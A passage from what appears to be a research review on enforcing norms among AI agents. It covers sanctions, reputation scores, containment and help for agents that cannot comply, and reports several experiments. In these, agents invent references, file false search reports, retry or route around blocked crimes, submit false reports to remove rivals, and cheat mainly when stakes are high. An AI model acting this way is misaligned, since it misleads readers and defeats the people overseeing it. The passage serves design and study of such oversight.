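| Cite only sources that exist | A failed search of library catalogues | Usually, though catalogues have gaps |
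| Cite only sources that support the claim | The source and the entry | Only by judgement |
| Report honestly what you found | Sometimes a log that contradicts the report | Rarely |
| Make a fair effort to find the best source | Usually none | No |

Looking at the act alone isn't enough to enforce the last two norms, because the act may look the same whether or not the agent broke the norm. An agent that reports finding no source may have searched for an hour or not at all. BAR-B addressed this problem by making the false report take as much effort as the honest work. The knowledge base could require a log of twenty searches with every such report, which would remove most of A's reason to skip the search. But B cannot search, so it could not file the report.

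A system could also enforce only the norms it can verify, but agents may then comply with those and neglect the others. If the knowledge base penalizes agents only for citing nonexistent sources, A can cite real papers that have nothing to do with its claims. Its entries would pass every catalogue check, and readers might take longer to notice the errors.

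## Do sanctions change how AI agents behave?

Ethereum's penalties take money from a person or company, who can respond by fixing or replacing the software. If the knowledge base deducts points from agent A and A's operator ignores this, the penalty works only if A itself changes its behavior. That can happen in three ways. Training can make A less likely to repeat a penalized act. A can read about the sanction, in its instructions or in a record of past events, and take it into account. Or the sanction can remove A's means of breaking the norm, for instance by suspending its account.

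A suspension stops A from inventing sources even if A does not respond to it. This is containment, or limiting the harm an agent can do whether or not it responds to incentives. A fine does not contain the agent, so it can only change the agent's behavior through training or through what the agent reads.

### Penalties during training

In reinforcement learning, a penalty lowers an agent's score, and the training program then makes the penalised action less likely. Tang, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), using a social dilemma called a public goods game. Each player decides whether to pay into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who paid nothing.

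In their version, five agents can each contribute 1 point and the pot triples. A contributor gets back 3/5 of its own point, so contributing loses it 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ points, contributing becomes the better choice when

0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, or δ > 0.1

The trained agents came close to this prediction. They all cooperated once the fine reached 0.3, even when imposing it took 1.4 points from the punisher. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if punishing took no more than 0.4 points.

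Agents also have to learn whom to punish. Under one earlier method, which rewarded agents for punishing, two agents playing a coin-collecting game ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Tang and colleagues instead had each agent learn which of the others' actions reduced its own score and punish only those. Their agents also punish less where punishment has not worked:

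chance of punishing = 1 − share of past periods in which punishment failed

If punishment failed in three periods out of four, the chance of punishment drops to 25%. This saves the punisher points but lets an agent that never responds defect more and more freely. Because the method is based only on harm, it would punish A and B alike. Training could teach B to leave out references but could not give it a search tool.

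Sanctions among learning agents can also sustain a bad norm. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any deviation with a temporary price war.

Most deployed language models do not learn in this way while they work, because their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, stay fixed between training runs. A fine can therefore affect such an agent only through its context, the text it reads before acting. If A starts every entry with no record of earlier fines, they cannot influence it.

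For a sanction to work, the model also has to act as if it cares about what it loses. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes set by a prompt, such as an instruction to maximise points, from stakes a model inherits through training. If researchers tell a model to maximise points, their experiment cannot show whether it would have tried to avoid a fine without that instruction.

### Public goods games with language models

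People contribute much more in public goods games when they can punish each other. In the human experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses for comparison, players contributed an average of 3.0 tokens out of 20 in the final round when nobody could punish, and 15.2 when they could.

Teo ran a similar game with groups of four agents built on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, using six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The game lasted ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In the punishment condition, a player could spend one token to take three from another player.

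| Players | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gave nobody a reason to contribute. The largest model directed its punishment at low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

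These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than the table suggests. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of fairly small models, and Teo's software recorded a punishment decision as zero whenever it could not read the answer. Teo's published prompts for the contribution decision also never mention punishment, whereas people in the original experiments knew that others could punish them. The prompts list past contributions and the player's earnings, so they may have shown a model that its earnings had dropped without showing why.

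In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) told seven copies of a model about the sanctions and, in each of 15 rounds, let each copy choose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group with no sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. If all seven were in the same group, an agent would end up with about 15.4 more tokens by contributing nothing than by contributing all 20. Each token spent on punishment removed three from its target, so if the other six agents each spent one, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained by not contributing.

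Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in the experiment that inspired the study. But it hardly punished anyone. It assigned 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people. The threat of punishment may still have raised contributions, but the study had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone, so it cannot show by how much.

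The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, and it contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. The agents that most needed deterring could avoid the sanctions by not joining that group. o3-mini, on its medium setting, always joined but contributed only about 11 tokens.

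Later models no longer show this divide between reasoning and other models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In games played only once, all of them defected almost every time except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal, so the instructions may explain some of the change.

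### CoordX World

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a sanctioned agent stops offending, in *Guardrails Between Agents*. Their simulated town, CoordX World, is based on an earlier simulation called Emergence World, where a society of agents built on xAI's Grok turned violent and all ten agents died within four days. CoordX World also has ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. Each agent takes one turn per game hour and has 39 tools for actions such as working, talking and voting. Four of the tools are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

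The researchers did 79 main runs across four studies and fixed their hypotheses before each study's main runs. Under prevention, software blocked agents from using the four crime tools. Under deterrence, the software allowed crimes, but a victim or witness could report them, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. When reports relied on witness evidence, the chance of proof matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. When every action had a signed record, reports of real crimes were always proven.

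The first study had 21 runs. Prevention reduced crime to zero, against an average of 12.3 crimes per run with no enforcement. Signing every action without using the record for anything made no clear difference. The second study, with 26 runs, added the two forms of deterrence. Its main comparison covered five runs of each condition:

| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
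|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Deterrence with witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Deterrence with a signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, committed 90% of the crimes in the second study. Total crime was higher under deterrence than with no enforcement, but crime by the other nine agents was lower. With so few runs, both differences could be partly due to chance.

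Victims in that study rarely reported crimes because they had to walk to a police station first. The third study let victims report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. The agents committed 154 crimes with witness evidence and 118 with the signed record. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, with a median gap of one game hour, or one turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. Anchor committed 233 crimes in at most 480 game hours, or about one every two hours, so there is no sign that sanctions delayed its next crime.

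However, the sanctions were too weak to deter even an agent that calculated perfectly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that an offender gained 80 points from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points when proof was certain and 34 when it depended on witnesses, both less than the gain. For the sanction to exceed the gain, victims would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations with certain proof, or 78% with witnesses.

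A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor either. When the researchers made the points earned by most crimes practically worthless, crime fell in three of six paired runs and rose in the other three. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Anchor resembles the "troll" in Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure, an offender that wants the sanction.

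The other agents may have responded to the threat. In the third study they committed 28 crimes with witness evidence and 11 with the signed record. But the instructions also differed. Agents were told that a reported crime "may be proven" in the witness condition and "is always proven" in the signed-record condition. The second wording might have reduced crime even without better proof.

In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which could host the whole platform. An honest host prevented every crime, while a host programmed to cheat let its own agents commit 71 crimes and had innocent agents sanctioned on false reports. The same cheating had no effect when every organisation checked actions for itself. Under the cheating host, agents from the two victimised organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host never upheld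 one, which is another sign that these agents did not adjust to consequences.

All of this evidence comes from one Grok model, in runs of two or three game days. A single agent, whose instructions pushed it towards crime, committed most of the crimes. The researchers also have an interest in the results, because two of them designed the protocol behind the signed record and all three designed the system that refuses crimes. They limited the effect of this interest by publishing every run, but nobody has repeated the experiment with other models.

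The absence of crime under prevention is also unsurprising, since software blocked the only four actions that counted as crimes. The agents' responses to the restrictions are more informative. In the runs with prevention, they kept trying, and the software refused 341 attempts. In another run, which allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching.

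### Sanctions compared with other mechanisms

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared sanctions with seven alternatives in a simulated market. Eighteen agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could defect by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. From round 51 the researchers added programs that always defected, eventually 16 of them. The figures below are the average points that an honest agent earned:

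| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator completes the trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator fines and suspends agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court fines defectors after a complaint | 206 | 852 |
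| Agents pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the last result to agents leaving punishment to others, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If nobody had paid to punish, honest agents should have earned about as much as they did with communication only. They earned 41% less, even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defectors arrived. They may have harmed one another with sanctions, or traded less to avoid them.

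The regulator did better. It issued warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. It made no difference to earnings in the first 50 rounds, but in the last 50 rounds, honest agents earned 319 points with it and 283 without it. The programmed defectors could not respond to a fine, so the gain probably came from the suspensions. The regulator also acted against any agent that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds. That rule would apply equally to agents that could not trade and agents that refused to.

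Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so the ranking of mechanisms with similar totals could easily change. Mediation's lead looks more secure because it came first in every period. Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed defectors with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market, and tried six versions of the instructions. The most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings under mediation by 13%, to 1,350 points.

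Tewolde and colleagues also found that mediation worked well. They compared it with contracts, repeated play and reputation in four social dilemmas. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), their models averaged 7% with no mechanism, 23% to 32% with reputation, 59% with repeated play, 70% with mediation and 80% with contracts. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, the averages for repeated play, mediation and contracts rose above 99%.

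They did not test third-party fines, but a contract can include a similar penalty. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects alone will pay the other 3 points. A lone defector then earns 2, the same as when compliers punished it. A complier now earns 3 whatever the other player does, because a cheated player receives 3 in compensation. Complying is therefore always the better choice, provided that someone enforces the payment and the players are trying to earn points.

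Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games but did worse than communication alone in the market study, probably because they took more effort there. In the games, the models voted on one contract and then made a single decision. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents also breached 21% of the contracts that came due, although the penalty was twice the value of a unit of goods.

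Mediation avoids much of this because the mediator carries out the trade, so neither side can defect. It resembles the refusal of crimes in CoordX World, except that agents choose whether to use it. An agent that intends to defect will not use a mediator, and its partners must then decide whether to deal with it directly.

### Where sanctions have helped

Some language models respond to penalties, as Gemini 3 Flash did when Okamoto and colleagues varied the enforcement described in its instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulation called Law in Silico, in which more severe penalties lowered crime in single decisions. In both cases, the agent read about the penalty before acting, so neither shows that being punished changes what an agent does next.

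Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a donation game in which costly punishment helped agents built on one model sustain cooperation. Successive generations of agents played the game, with selection between generations. Selection can change a population even if no individual agent learns, because strategies that attract punishment may leave fewer successors.

A fine can also become a weaker deterrent over time. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a public goods game in which a leader can fine the other players, and notes that such punishment can sustain cooperation by making free-riding costly. But a fine in this game cannot exceed the player's remaining balance, so a player with a balance of zero can defect again without losing anything.

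In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose and vote on binding laws, including penalties and exile. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with these laws, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were scarce, the laws made little difference. Nearly half of the proposed laws limited catches, so penalties may have contributed little to the improvement.

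### Agents that do not respond

Anchor was able to comply. It had 35 tools that were not crimes, and the other nine agents ran on the same model and seldom offended. Offering Anchor help would have been pointless, but the sanctions did not work on it either. Whether an agent can comply and whether it responds to incentives are separate questions, and a system needs an answer to both:

| | Responds to sanctions | Does not respond |
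|---|---|---|
| **Able to comply** | Sanction it | Contain it |
| **Unable to comply** | Help it, or let it decline the task | Help it, and contain it until the help works |

Agent A belongs in the top-left cell if a large enough fine would stop it from inventing sources, and with Anchor if no fine would. Agent B might respond to a sanction by leaving out references, but only if it can tell which ones are invented.

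A system can find out whether an agent responds to sanctions by watching what it does after one. Suppose responsive agents repeat a violation within a day of a sanction 20% of the time, unresponsive agents do so 80% of the time, and reviewers initially consider both types equally likely. The probability that the agent is responsive falls to 20% after one repeat and about 6% after two, so reviewers could reach a conclusion after a few sanctions.

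Before relying on sanctions, reviewers must check that the expected sanction exceeds the gain from the violation and that the agent is able to comply. If the sanction is too small, a calculating agent will repeat the violation. An agent that cannot comply may keep inventing references no matter how many times it is fined.

Once reviewers conclude that an agent is unresponsive, the decision to contain it should probably not depend on a vote by the other agents. Rehm had models vote on the same exile law in two forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot showed which agent would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot showed no effects.

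The knowledge base could contain an agent like Anchor by rejecting any reference that a program cannot find in a library catalogue. This would replace the norm against invented sources with a hard control, which would also stop A and B from citing them. It would also reject some real references from journals that the catalogue doesn't cover. A could then switch to citing real papers that don't support its claims, just as the agents in CoordX World moved from intimidation to punching. To prevent this, someone would have to read A's entries before publication. That takes more work than a catalogue search, but it could be limited to agents that have already ignored a sanction.

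## How should a reputation score treat honest errors and bad faith?

Reading every entry before publication would take too long, so reviewers have to choose which agents to check closely, and a reputation score can guide that choice. But the usual score only counts good and bad acts, so an agent that makes honest mistakes gets the same score as one that cheats equally often.

### The Beta reputation score

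Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online commerce that needs only two counts. Let v be the number of times an agent complied with a norm and f the number of times it broke it. In its general form, the score is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

The constants α and β act as imaginary past acts, α good and β bad, that give newcomers a score before they have done anything. With α = 2 and β = 1, a newcomer starts at 2/3. One violation lowers that to 1/2, while an agent with 97 good acts would only drop from 0.99 to 0.98. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown probability, in this case the agent's chance of complying. The score ρ is the best estimate of that chance.

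Designers still use the method. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where AI agents can look up a tool or service before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Cairn combines the ratings in a Beta model that gives older ratings less weight.

Suppose agent C, which sometimes misreads its search results, writes 100 entries and puts an invented reference in 10 of them. Agent A does the same, but deliberately. Both score 92/103, or 0.89.

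The score does not show that A can choose which 10 entries to cheat on. *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005) describes "confidence game" strategies, in which an agent cooperates when little is at stake and cheats when a lot is. In the paper's experiments, the value of each round follows an exponential distribution, so most rounds are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. An agent that cheats only in the most valuable tenth of such rounds cheats on 33% of the total value, whereas one that errs in a random tenth spoils about 10%. Weighting each act by its value would reveal the difference, if reviewers could estimate the values.

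### False reports against competitors

If the counts come from agents reporting each other's violations, a cheat can harm a rival with a false report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt tested how often this happens and what prevents it.

They built three simulated environments. In one, marketing agents post about products and compete for simulated users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and the users pick a winner. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock can collapse. Each environment has norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents can report each other over 15 rounds, and any agent the system removes stops earning.

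Half of the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others by instructing the model to win at all costs, and some versions of the instructions also suggested misusing the reports.

At first, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents broke more norms than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. Reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

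In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest. Removing any rival helps an agent win votes, but in a shared lake it gains most by removing those that overfish. Agents instructed to win at all costs, however, filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways of handling a report

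Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the system does with a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target |
| Checked | Has a small language model check the target's recent actions, and removes the target if the check finds a clear violation |
| Backfire | Does the same check, but removes the reporter if the check rejects the report |
| RepVote | Weights the report by the reporter's reputation, and checks the target once enough weight has accumulated |
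| EscRepVote | Works like RepVote, but lowers the reporter's reputation more with each further false report |

RepVote uses the Beta score with α = 2 and β = 1, but v and f now count an agent's valid and false reports. The score therefore measures only how reliably the agent reports. When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's score to the target's suspicion total. The system runs a check once the total reaches 2/3, so a newcomer can trigger one alone. It then updates the score of every agent that contributed and resets the total to zero.

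EscRepVote replaces f with a growing penalty:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, an agent's first false report adds 3 to the denominator, its second adds 6 and its third adds 9.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A result of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. They tested 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, including these:

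| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told explicitly to abuse reports | Lowest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

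EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it needed less checking than Checked in eight of them. Backfire had some of the best results and also the worst one. It works very well against agents that constantly file false reports, because each rejected report removes one of these agents.

Backfire's weakness is that it removes an agent after a single rejected report, whatever the reason for the rejection. An honest agent that is right in 90% of its reports has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of surviving ten of them. The checker can also reject a correct report, which removes an honest agent that made no mistake. In the chatbot environment with fine-tuned bad agents, Backfire did worse than removing agents at random.

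EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report, but it does reduce that agent's influence. It removes bad agents only when other agents' reports about them pass the check. An honest mistake therefore does much less damage, at least at first.

### How escalation silences honest agents

An agent with 10 valid reports and 5 false ones scores 12/18, or 0.67, under RepVote and 12/58, or 0.21, under EscRepVote.

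The harsher formula is meant to stop what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, where an agent files valid reports to offset its false ones. Under RepVote, two valid reports make up for each false one, so an agent can file 100 false reports out of 300 and still finish with a newcomer's score of 2/3. The limit on false reports would be 42 if each counted three times without escalation, and it is 9 with escalation.

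The limit of 9 also applies to honest agents, and one that is right 90% of the time will make about 30 mistakes in 300 reports. Its score develops like this:

| Reports filed | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

After about 20 reports, one more mistake leaves the agent unable to trigger a check by itself. By 100 reports, it takes two reports with that score to trigger one, and by 1,000 it takes twelve. Being more accurate only delays this. The score of an agent that is right 99% of the time falls below 2/3 after about 3,200 reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score tends to zero for any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports, however small. They present this as a strength because it leaves abusers no safe rate of abuse, but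 it also applies to honest agents that make errors at any steady rate. Their simulations lasted only 15 rounds, which is probably too short for the problem to show.

The fixed triple penalty looks like a reasonable compromise if honest agents are fairly accurate. It would keep the agent with 90% accuracy at 0.75 indefinitely, but a deliberate abuser could also falsify up to one report in seven without falling below 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt analyse this version mathematically but leave it out of their comparison. Letting old mistakes fade from the record would also protect honest agents.

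If an honest agent and an abuser file false reports equally often, any penalty based on the number of false reports will treat them the same. The system needs some evidence of why each report was false to treat them differently.

### Separate scores for competence and good faith

A system could use that evidence to keep two scores, one for competence and one for integrity. Smith and desJardins define competence as the probability that an agent carries out the action it intended. They define integrity as commitment to reputation, and model it with γ, the agent's estimate of the chance that the game continues after each round. An agent that expects the game to end soon has little reason to protect its reputation.

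They tested the idea in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied in each round by a random number M that averages 1. Suppose that one defection ends cooperation for good. Defecting against a complier then gains 2M points now and loses an average of 2 points in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is γ/(1 − γ), so cheating pays if

M > γ / (1 − γ)

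When γ is 0.9, M has to exceed 9, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds. When γ is 0.8, M has to exceed only 4, which happens about once in 55 rounds.

The experiments broadly fit this calculation. Smith and desJardins started with six strategies in equal numbers and let the more successful ones spread over 1,000 generations. With γ at 0.9 and perfect competence, constant defection died out and none of the remaining strategies had an advantage. With γ at 0.8, the strategies that took their own γ into account eliminated all the others, including tit-for-tat.

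Smith and desJardins then lowered competence to 0.8, so that one intended move in five failed, and tit-for-tat won easily. Two of the strategies that modelled competence survived, but in low numbers. They attribute this to their assumption that a player who suffers a defection will never cooperate again. The strategies used the exact accident rate but made no allowance for forgiveness. So the approach did best when every agent was fully competent, which is when a separate competence score is least useful.

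The strategies also received correct values for both qualities, and a real system would have to estimate them. Smith and desJardins (2009), in *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, took up that problem later. In the knowledge base, reviewers could use the tests for telling unwilling agents from unable ones to decide which score a violation should lower:

| | Competence score | Good-faith score |
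|---|---|---|
| What lowers it | Errors the agent lacked the means or skill to avoid | False statements about its work or tools, and violations that stop when someone is watching |
| What raises it | Success at the same kind of task | Admitting errors, declining tasks it cannot do, and complying when cheating would have paid |
| What it controls | Which tasks the agent receives | How closely reviewers check its work, and whether they take its word for anything |

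Agent B would have a low competence score for finding references and perhaps a high one for formatting them, so it would keep the formatting work with only light checks. Agent A could still get the difficult entries, but someone would read each one before publication. With a single score, reviewers would have to treat both agents the same way, and would either waste time checking B's formatting or publish A's references unread.

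*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that hand tasks to each other. An agent's reputation would be a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work, rather than a single number. The proposal would also score agents on transparency and safety, based on how they carried out a task, such as how clear their reasoning was and whether they followed the protocol. Low-trust agents would face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of their transactions, while trusted agents would work with minimal intervention.

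Two scores would also reduce the harm that escalation does to honest agents. Suppose A and C each have 90 good entries and 10 with invented references. Reviewers attribute nine of A's violations to bad faith and mistakenly do the same for one of C's. If only those violations lower the good-faith score, and EscRepVote's growing penalty applies, A scores 0.40 and C scores 0.96. A single score with the same penalty would give both 0.36.

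C is still not completely safe. If reviewers keep misjudging one in ten of its errors, its good-faith score falls to 0.84 after 1,000 entries and 0.37 after 10,000. This is the same decline as with a single score, but about a hundred times slower. A system that runs for long enough would need to cap the penalty or let old evidence fade here too.

### How a cheat could shift the blame

An agent that cheats will want its violations to count against whichever score matters less to it. Agent A could invent references only on difficult entries, where honest agents also make mistakes, or only during a real outage of its search tool. It could also try to look careless by spreading its invented references evenly over valuable and worthless entries, though it would gain less that way.

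The ban on adding references, which would discourage false claims of a missing tool, would also work here, because a low competence score would then keep A from getting the promotions it was cheating for. Shifting blame works better for an agent that wants to do damage and does not care which tasks it gets.

A cheat could also divide its violations between the two scores. Suppose both use the RepVote formula and an agent keeps its privileges as long as each stays at or above 2/3. The agent could break the norm in 100 of 300 entries under a single score, but in 150 under two scores if it got reviewers to count 75 against competence and 75 against good faith. To prevent this, the system could keep the overall score as well and restrict any agent whose total number of violations is too high, whatever the causes.

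### Do language-model agents act on reputations?

For a reputation to influence behaviour, other agents must also act on it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip is enough to make them do so. Their agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up c points to give a recipient b points, with b larger than c. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor, but it could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

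Each donor became a recipient in the next round. An agent that refuses to help saves c points now but may lose b points in the next round if other agents act on the gossip. If the agent gives the next round a weight of γ relative to this one, helping can be worthwhile when γb is at least c.

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight helped 60% to 100% of the time. The agents gradually stopped helping an agent programmed to defect. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. Agents built on most of the models still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

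Tewolde and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they gave models a record of a partner's past moves instead of written opinions. Cooperation fell from 32% to 23% when the record also included the moves of the partner's earlier partners, although an agent needs that information to tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. Shorter records worked better than longer ones.

The models punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

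The form of the information may explain part of the difference between the two studies. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant. Even with the convention, several models did worse than with written messages. In a written message, an agent can also give a reason for a failure to help, such as a broken search tool. But every defector in these robustness tests was able to help, so the tests cannot show whether agents would be more lenient towards one that was not.

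*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) cites several studies in which language models formed reputations and helped those who had helped others, including *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* by Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa. Chen tested whether an agent's record outweighs its group membership by having each model divide points between a member of its own group with a stingy record and an outsider with a generous one. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

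In the knowledge base, an agent built on a small model might therefore trust A because they share an operator, regardless of A's record. Better scores would do little to change that. The system could instead apply the scores itself when assigning tasks and checks, so other agents don't have to interpret them.

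## What help should go to agents that cannot comply?

A low competence score can keep agent B away from work that needs references, but it will not help B find any. Assistance has to supply what the agent lacks, and that depends on the cause:

| Cause | Help | In the knowledge base | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the norm or misreads it | Clearer rules | Send every new agent the citation rule with examples | Whoever wrote the rule |
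| It lacks a tool or data | The tool, or access to the data | Give B a search tool | The operator, sometimes with a contribution from others |
| It has malfunctioned | Repair | Restore the last version that worked | The operator |
| It lacks skill | An easier task or a partner | Have another agent check how agent C reads its search results | Whoever wants the agent's other work |
| Nothing else works | A reduced duty | Let B write "source needed" | Readers, who get less complete entries |

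These repairs can be temporary or lasting. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) distinguishes returning an agent to an earlier saved state from changing its instructions or tools so that the failure doesn't recur.

To give an agent easier work, the system has to assign it a different task, because telling the agent what it is bad at does little good. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) told five models that they were unreliable at certain kinds of problem. Accuracy on those problems fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, so the models still attempted many of them and often got them right. Four of the five models also became less accurate on the problems they were supposed to handle.

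Matching the help to the cause matters most when there are few chances to get it right. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, simulated 100 tasks in which tools timed out, returned outdated information or failed in other ways. They compared repeating the failed step, replanning the whole task, and choosing a remedy to suit the likely cause. For outdated information, for example, the matched remedy was a fresh search. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

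| Recovery attempts allowed | Repeat | Replan | Matched remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Blind repetition does almost as well as diagnosis when an agent gets five attempts, so there is little reason to diagnose a fault when retrying is easy. The faults were also artificial. In a test with a live model and simulated tools, all three methods completed all 15 tasks.

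Most of these faults produced an error message, but B's invented references do not. When Babu and Agrawal made the tools return wrong but plausible answers, 17.6% of the results were wrong without anyone noticing. A step that checked the answers reduced this to zero. B will get no help until somebody looks up its references.

### How teams cope with a weak member

An agent may not need repair if its teammates can correct its mistakes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six team designs. Scores fell by 24 points out of 100 in teams where each agent passed its work to the next, by 11 in teams of equals that talked to each other, and by 6 in hierarchies, where an agent at the top usually saw several answers to the same question.

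They then added two kinds of correction to a chain of three agents that wrote and tested programs. One let the members challenge each other's work, and the other used an extra agent to inspect and correct every message. Without a faulty agent, the team scored 76.2.

| | Coder told to make subtle mistakes | Software inserts mistakes into the coder's messages |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.3 | 40.9 |
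| Members challenge each other | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| An inspector corrects messages | 74.4 | 67.7 |
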